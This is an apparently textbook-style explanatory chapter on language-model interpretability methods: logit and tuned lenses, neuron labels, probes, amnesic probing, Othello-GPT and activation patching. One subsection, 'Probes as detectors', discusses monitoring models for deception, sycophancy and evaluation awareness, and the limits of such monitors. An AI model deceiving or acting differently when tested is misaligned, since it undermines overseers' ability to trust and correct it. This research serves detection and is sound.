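logit lens = Norm(h) · W_U

The logit lens needs no training. It sets the later layers' contributions to zero and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In a toy example, the stream holds two numbers, Norm divides them by the length of the vector, and the vocabulary is "Mary", "John" and "the". The output matrix gives these tokens the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1), and each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the rescaled stream. The stream is (3, 4) after layer 6, and the later layers add (5, 2).

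| | Stream | After Norm | Scores: Mary, John, the | Probabilities: Mary, John, the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at layer 6 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2, 1.6, −0.2 | 37%, 54%, 9% |
| Model's output | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6, 1.2, 0.2 | 52%, 35%, 13% |

The calculation shows only that "John" would rank first if the layer 6 vector went straight to the output layer. In the real model, the later layers take that vector, (3, 4), as their input and compute (5, 2) from it, so the vector that favours "John" under the lens may be what leads the model to "Mary". The two rows are therefore not enough to show that the model first thought of John and then changed its mind.

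On GPT-2, the lens tends to approach the model's final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer, so it appears to show a prediction taking shape. It often fails on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two other open language models, the lens's top token was often the current input token in more than half of the layers.

### Why early layers read as nonsense, and the tuned lens

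Training fits the output matrix to decode the last layer's vectors, but doesn't force earlier layers to use the same format. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart. Later layers may also add roughly the same vector on every input. The model's output can depend on this constant vector, but the logit lens leaves it out.

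The resulting distortion can be large. For GPT-Neo, another open model, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large body of text and compared them with the average of the model's own predictions. In most layers the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits on a measure of the distance between probability distributions. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from one family differed by 0.0068 bits, though one model was about 75 times larger than the other.

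Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a trained correction for each layer:

tuned lens = Norm(A·h + b) · W_U

The matrix A translates from the layer's format into the last layer's, and the vector b stands in for the constant that the later layers usually add. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Across the models tested, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens.

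In the toy example, suppose training produces a matrix that swaps the two numbers, with b set to zero. The tuned lens then turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), which Norm rescales to (0.8, 0.6), and its output matches the model's exactly, with "Mary" at 52%. We can't tell from this output whether layer 6 had already computed "Mary" and stored it in a different format, or whether the later layers compute "Mary" from (3, 4) and the matrix has learned a shortcut to the same result.

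This is why the tuned lens ranks close to the next tier. Belrose and colleagues call it a probe, and they chose its target with the known weaknesses of probes in mind. It learns to match the model's own output instead of labels supplied by people, so its training does not reward extracting information beyond what the model has learned. They also tested it by intervention, erasing individual directions from the residual stream at one layer of a small model. Directions with a large effect on the lens usually had a large effect on the model as well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence for the lens at that layer.

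### How the lenses compare in 2025 and 2026

A lens that predicts the final output well may be bad at showing the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt has the answer "red" and requires the intermediate concept "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, and meaningless fragments in the lower layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only lower in its list of predictions. Across all six sets, the tuned lens recovered fewer intermediate concepts than the logit lens.

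The researchers' own method, the Jacobian lens, did best on every set. It replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix with one calculated by averaging, over a thousand texts, the effect of a small change in the activation on the last layers. On the prompts with several steps, erasing the directions it identified also changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing those from the other lenses.

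*J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), an amateur's attempt to reproduce the method, found that the plain logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. This conflicts less with the original work than the title implies. The main test was how well each lens recovered the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at that. The post also tested tokens further ahead, where the Jacobian lens's poor result is harder to dismiss, but it did not test hidden intermediate steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

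Studies disagree more sharply about what the tuned lens shows in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that its top predictions there are mostly very common words, while the logit lens mostly produces rare ones. After checking whether the lens's training was responsible, the paper concludes that the common words reflect what the early layers contain. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's whole advantage came from the constant b. Because b is the same for every input, the lens was in effect predicting common words in those layers without using the activation. The two studies used different models and checks, and both findings might be correct for the models tested.

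The uncorrected logit lens works better than the tuned lens for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a vector would best steer the output. The logit lens pointed to the best layer or one close to it in four of five families of tasks, while the tuned lens did so in only one. On analogies, the tuned lens was off by three layers, and steering at the layer it indicated achieved only 8% of the best result.

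Both lenses can also miss information that is present. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. In the most favourable case, only 5.3% of the top tokens that the tuned lens produced from these vectors were correct answers, compared with 3.4% for the logit lens. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Probes could extract the answer to simple arithmetic problems by layer 5, but the logit lens revealed it only much later. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that an individual head also scores low under either lens if its output points towards the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it.

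The opposite error is also possible. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Barez and colleagues class the logit lens as correlational because it does not test what role the decoded tokens play.

### Labels from the texts that activate a neuron

Another common kind of description labels a single neuron. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, sorts them by how strongly the neuron responds, and looks for a shared theme among those at the top. If the top ten are all about ships, the researcher labels it the ship neuron.

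The label a neuron receives depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, repeated the labelling procedure with several datasets and found that neurons in BERT's final layer often showed a clear pattern in each dataset, but a different one each time. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Each label fairly described the texts the researcher had read, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the neuron's meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing such hypotheses on more than one dataset.

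The problem may be smaller for some neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next token, which are more likely to behave consistently, and drew its examples from a deliberately varied collection of texts. According to the paper, the illusion could still arise for a neuron that reaches its maximum activation in only one type of text. The paper also does not examine what these neurons do at lower activations, which top examples never show.

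Much recent work labels features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and each item is a feature. There are too many features for people to label, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. An automatic test then scores the label by how well it predicts which other texts activate the feature.

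Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of scoring to transformers with random weights. Features from these untrained models received scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network receives a different vector for each word. A feature may therefore respond reliably to the word "Monday", and the label "Monday" will then predict its activity very well. A high score is thus evidence that the label fits the feature's activity, but arguing that the feature reflects something the model learned requires at least a comparison with an untrained copy. A claim that the model uses the feature requires an intervention.

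### Claims a description can support

For the sentence about Mary and John, an attention map can show that a certain head gives "Mary" 80% of its weight at the final position. A logit lens can show that the residual stream after layer 9, sent straight to the output layer, ranks "Mary" first. Other researchers can repeat either measurement on thousands of prompts. These measurements suggest the hypotheses that the head copies the name and that the model has settled on its answer by layer 9. Such hypotheses are useful because they can narrow a search from 144 heads to a handful worth testing.

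Descriptions can also count against a hypothesis, and a small attention weight is often more informative for this than a large one. A head's output is a weighted sum, so a head that gives "Mary" almost no weight gets almost nothing directly from that position, unless the vector there is exceptionally large. An earlier head could still have copied the name to another position that this head reads from. The absence of "Mary" from a logit lens reading is much weaker evidence, since function vectors can change a model's behaviour even when the relevant words don't appear in the reading.

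## Probes and control tasks, 2016 onwards

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property and trains a small classifier to predict it from the model's activations. Unlike the logit lens, which describes an activation only in terms of the model's vocabulary, a probe can be used for the many properties of interest that have no token of their own, such as whether a name belongs to the giver or the recipient.

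### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small distinguishes givers from recipients after layer 6. She writes 10,000 sentences about Mary and John. In half of them John gives something ("John gave a drink to Mary"), and in the other half he receives it ("Mary gave a drink to John"). She runs each sentence through the model, records the 768 numbers in the residual stream at "John", and labels them "giver" or "recipient". She then fits a classifier to 8,000 of these labelled vectors:

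P(giver) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a single number, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes only w and b, not GPT-2's weights, and GPT-2 never receives the probe's output. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on the 2,000 sentences she held back.

An accuracy of 98% would show that some weighted sum of the activations at that layer and position separates givers from recipients in sentences like hers. The probe might still not be detecting the role itself, because "John" follows "to" whenever he is the recipient in these sentences, and a probe that detected only a preceding "to" would do just as well.

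In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes on the layers of image classifiers to predict each image's category. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last of the model's main blocks. But probes can also do well on a network that has learned nothing. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on the untrained layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on an untrained version of the model.

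### Random labels as a control

A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. Most English words usually appear as one part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise a tag for it and label most text correctly, even if the model had not learned any grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity. They studied ELMo, an LSTM language model, on newspaper text annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in roughly the proportions in which tags occur in real text, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "run" drew the adjective tag, it would count as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run". Because no rule of grammar connects the words to their random tags, a probe can only learn the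 tags one word at a time and has to guess for words that were not in its training data.

Their measure combines the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, which can combine features in nonlinear ways. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percentages and percentage points:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
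|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with its weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 on random tags. The larger probe could have reached most of its 97.3% by identifying each word and mapping it to its usual tag, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The control result shows that the probe had the capacity to do this, but doesn't prove that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed some of that capacity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help here. With a typical amount of dropout, the larger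 probe's selectivity was 4.1.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would give the probe a small advantage there unrelated to how well the layer represents grammar. The same probe got 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes the second layer from an untrained network. The untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6, however, so the probe probably relied more on word identity there.

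### What a control task leaves untested

The control task tests the probe, because ELMo was not trained on the random tags and a probe that predicts them must have learned the mapping itself. But the probe still needs activations that distinguish one word from another, and some activations make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes were applied to a model with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

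High selectivity means that a probe is much more accurate on the real task than on the control task. This is evidence that the probe is not just memorising words, which strengthens the claim that the property is decodable from the activations. It cannot show that the model uses the property, because neither accuracy depends on what later layers do with the activations.

The control also covers only one kind of shortcut. In the Mary and John example, a probe that detects "to" could have high selectivity, because that cue would not help it predict a random label for each word.

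Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging in the same two steps, drawing a random tag for each word and then relabelling the text with those tags.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned what probing was supposed to measure. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation holds about a property, the natural quantity is mutual information:

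I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, such as a word's part of speech, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A model computes its activations from the sentence and nothing else, and processing cannot add information about T. For a sentence S, then,

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

A representation computed from a sentence cannot hold more information about a property than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add that the two amounts are equal if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations. In that case, BERT's activations for a whole sentence would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and we would know this without training a probe.

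Pimentel and colleagues argue that restricting the probe is a mistake. A probe's errors give an upper limit on H(T | R), the uncertainty about the tag T that remains given the representation R. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so researchers should use the best one available. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A control task gives every word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. This also makes the control a pure test of memory, and they see no reason to penalise memory when people rely on it to learn words.

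They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For grammatical relations between words, their estimates favoured BERT in all 11 languages, but by at most about 12%, in English. For parts of speech, the estimates favoured BERT in only five languages and put it slightly behind in the other six. BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors, because the activations at a word also identify the word. The probes just extracted less of it from the available data, which shows a limit of the theory.

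Most people who use probes arguably want to know how easy a property is to extract. Alain and Bengio gave the example of a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains the same information as the picture, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the picture. Ease of extraction also matters because a model's later layers can do only limited processing on an activation. Pimentel and colleagues accept it as a reasonable goal and urge researchers to define it properly, but they do not attempt a definition themselves. Their argument rules out describing a probe's accuracy as the amount of information a layer contains.

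### Description length

Voita and Titov offered such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Alice has a set of activations and their correct labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits.

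Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the cost has to include the probe as well. In one version, Alice first sends a small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t labels in the first block,

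description length = t · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. If the property is easy to extract, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the remaining labels cost little. If the probe has to memorise thousands of separate words, it stays expensive for much longer.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe that has two hidden layers:

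| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. As expected, the description length was almost twice as long for the random tags as for the real ones. The result did not depend much on the probe. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second way of calculating the length, which includes the probe's weights directly, gave similar results.

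Description length is a better measure than accuracy of how readily a probe can learn a property from a representation. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues for judging accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone is easy to game. Description length is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But it has the same limitation as selectivity, because both are computed from activations, labels and a probe, and a property whose labels take few bits to transmit may still play no part in the model's answer.

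### Properties that a model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that this can happen. They trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another, using selected examples from MNLI. One group of models trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. A comparison group trained on the same number of ordinary examples, with mixed tenses.

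Probes then predicted tense from the models' sentence vectors, a task on which guessing would score 50%. For a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% on the model trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the comparison model. Results were similar for predicting whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Memorising words cannot explain these scores, because the words that marked the property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences.

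Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, the tense probe's accuracy dropped to about 63% in both groups, which is still above chance. Training on varied tenses still made almost no difference.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model decides whether two strings begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, so its presence had no bearing on the answer. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although less well when the model was smaller. A network with spare capacity may therefore encode information that its task doesn't require.

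These models were much simpler than a current transformer, but a single clear case is enough to refute the inference from "decodable" to "used".

### Amnesic probing

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They first train a linear probe for the property, then delete the direction it relies on from every activation. For a single direction w of length 1, the edited activation is

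h′ = h − (h · w) w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and a probe that uses only the first number can't use it to predict the property. Another probe might still find the property in other directions, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new probe on the edited activations, deletes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then uses the edited activations to predict the word at each position.

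Any damage to an activation may hurt the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
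| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted where phrases start and end far more accurately than the about 59% expected from always giving the more common answer, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation with confidence, so the phrase-boundary result is more persuasive.

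Even these results show only that BERT's output layer did not need phrase boundaries. BERT may have used them in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed the properties at earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most around layers 5 to 7, although removing phrase starts had only a small effect.

### Did the removal hit its target?

The large effects in the table are less reliable because INLP removes so much. For grammatical relations, it deleted 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the damage could have come from the number of directions deleted. Restoring the correct labels and retraining the output layer raised accuracy only to 73.8%, another sign that INLP had destroyed more than grammatical relations.

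In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with two methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, which is the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the other labels. LEACE is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The figures below give BERT's word prediction accuracy after removal, with the result for random directions in brackets.

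| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT used either property. With the other methods, targeted deletion always did more damage. The results therefore still support the original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but the effect looks much smaller. Removing the 45 tags lowers accuracy from 94% to about 65% or 71%, rather than to 12%.

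Gentler deletion doesn't solve a further problem, which is that a probe for one concept can also pick up a correlated one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a model that predicts a person's profession from text, where profession is correlated with gender. Suppose that one number in the activation represents profession and another represents gender. The second number is enough for a gender probe to reach perfect accuracy, but they prove that, under fairly general conditions, a standard linear probe will also give some weight to profession, because doing so separates the genders by a wider margin. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the information about profession. The model gets worse at its task, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it had been using gender.

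Mean projection and LEACE have a version of the same problem. If nouns and verbs differ in typical position or frequency as well as in grammar, deleting the difference between their average representations also removes some information about position or frequency. An amnesic experiment is better evidence than a probe alone that a model uses a property, but it tests whether the model uses whatever was deleted, which may not match the named property exactly.

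### A board game inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these difficulties by changing a property's value instead of erasing it. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", with no rules or description of the board, and the model learned to predict the next move.

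After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on a test set that included them, so the model had not just memorised games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. At best, linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Adding a hidden layer to the probes cut the error rate to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network, but it stayed at about 26% on the untrained one. These probes had the same capacity on both networks, so they are unlikely to have worked out the board by themselves from a record of the moves.

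The probe's low error rate could not show whether the model used the board. To test this, the researchers chose one disc and adjusted the model's activations until the probe read it as the opposite colour. They made this edit at the latest move and repeated it at each subsequent layer, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, and the edits could shift the model's predictions towards the moves that were legal on the altered board. This is evidence that the model used the board, because its predictions should not have changed if it had not used the information that the probe was reading.

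The poor result with linear probes depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes can read this well. A toy calculation shows why black and white are harder. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t equals that product, so a linear probe for "black" fails even when both numbers are present in the model's activations.

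With the right labels, vector addition was enough to control the model's moves. This episode also shows why negative results need caution. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use a property that a probe predicts no better than chance, but this holds only if the probe can read every format that the model can.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model that first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that separate linear probes do not capture structure in the game, where squares and colours are distinct concepts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that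 they all learned similar features of the board. This extends the original finding to more models but adds no causal evidence for it.

### Probes as detectors

A company might train a probe to detect false or deceptive answers rather than to explain how the model works. Such a probe only has to predict reliably, so it can be useful even if the model does not use the direction that the probe detects. *LPASS* (2025), which uses linear probes in work on detecting security flaws in code, lists practical uses for them, including reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probes for evaluation awareness described earlier could also serve as detectors, whether or not the models act on the difference between a test and real use.

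Reliable prediction is still a demanding standard, because a probe will be used on data that differ from its training data. A researcher might train a truth probe on simple statements about cities and then apply it to medical advice. If the false statements in training contained more negations, the probe may have learned to detect the word "not". Deception is harder to probe for because researchers also have to produce labelled examples of it. If they do this by instructing the model to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction, and will then miss deception that occurs without one.

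Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging probes against two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from some simple part of the input, such as the words of a statement without any help from the model. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the whole input, which no probe can exceed, for the reason that Pimentel and colleagues gave. The useful quantity is how far a probe gets from one to the other:

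share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg revisited four well-known studies that had used probes on language models to predict the locations of places, the state of an Othello board, whether statements are true, and the user's demographic group. Garg compared the results with a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A truth probe with high accuracy might therefore add little to what a classifier could predict from the text.

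The same calculation can distinguish between two reasons why a probe's score falls on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the true effect varies between studies. Garg then used a probe to predict the total weight the studies should receive. The scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

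| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Changed, with noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third on the new data, and its ceiling fell too, because noisier studies provide less information about how much the true effect varies. The probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before, so the model still represented most of it, and the lower score reflects the reduced information rather than a breakdown in the model's representation.

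This correction matters for an explanation, but it helps little when the probe is used as a detector. A detector that recovers 82% of the available information will still miss cases if little information is available. It should be judged by its raw performance on the data it will be used on, including its false alarm rate. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. The probe might still be useful as a first filter before a more expensive check.

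Good detection also doesn't imply control. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a linear probe is highly accurate but pushing the activations along its direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Such a probe can still be used for monitoring, but a claim about what drives the behaviour needs an experiment that changes the activations and measures the output.

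## Activation patching and whether a component is used, 2020 onwards

Researchers intervened inside networks before activation patching existed. Mueller and colleagues date the current wave of this work to 2017 and 2018, when some researchers began forcing individual neurons on or off and others used a probe's gradients to edit activations. Activation patching, which became the standard method after 2020, replaces an activation with one from another run. If the output changes, later parts of the model depend on that activation.

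### Direct and indirect effects

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug for a disease gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output.

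They studied gender bias. In one example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find out how much of such a change passes through one component, let y(x, z) be the ratio when the prompt is x and the component has the value z. If the changed prompt x′ gives the component the value z′, then

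total effect = y(x′, z′) − y(x, z)

direct effect = y(x′, z) − y(x, z)

indirect effect = y(x, z′) − y(x, z)

To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran the model on "nurse" while setting one component to the value it has on "man". They divided each effect by the original ratio because that ratio varied widely between prompts.

Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. If the output changes only when the prompt and the component both change, the total effect can be 1 while the direct and indirect effects are both 0. For attention heads in GPT-2, the sum came close to the total, but this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

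Their main dataset had 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so nearly all of it came from training. Changing the most influential 4% of neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. For attention, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation depends on whom "she" refers to. Ten of the 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144. Many of the other heads reduced the effect.

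The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, far below the 112 they produced together. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio of probabilities, because contributions that add in the logits multiply in that ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4.7%, their separate effects would sum to 4.7, but together they would multiply the ratio by almost 100. Vig and colleagues report, however, that their results held under other measures of bias.

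### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to look for where a model recalls facts. They called their version causal tracing and ran it on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

The researchers ran each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", through the model in three ways. The clean run was unmodified. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which removed most of the information about the subject. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the residual stream at one layer and one token to its clean value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state carried enough information about the subject to bring back the answer.

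Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect that Meng and colleagues report as 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. Late states at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the answer is almost complete by then.

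Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

The figures for MLP and attention come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output usually had a negligible effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the effect of patching such a window with the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum. One possible reason is that patching a window also keeps corrupted information from entering between its layers. A window's effect is therefore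 evidence about the whole group of layers, but only weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

Causal tracing is still in use. For example, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces it on a more recent model, Gemma-2-2B, to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact (explained in its appendix).

### The procedure and the recovery score

For the task with Mary and John, a researcher would proceed as follows.

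1. Choose a clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. Here the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, always as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
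4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head, with the stored clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the new logit difference.
6. Repeat for every head, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Researchers usually report the result as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

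Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The recovery is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 50%.

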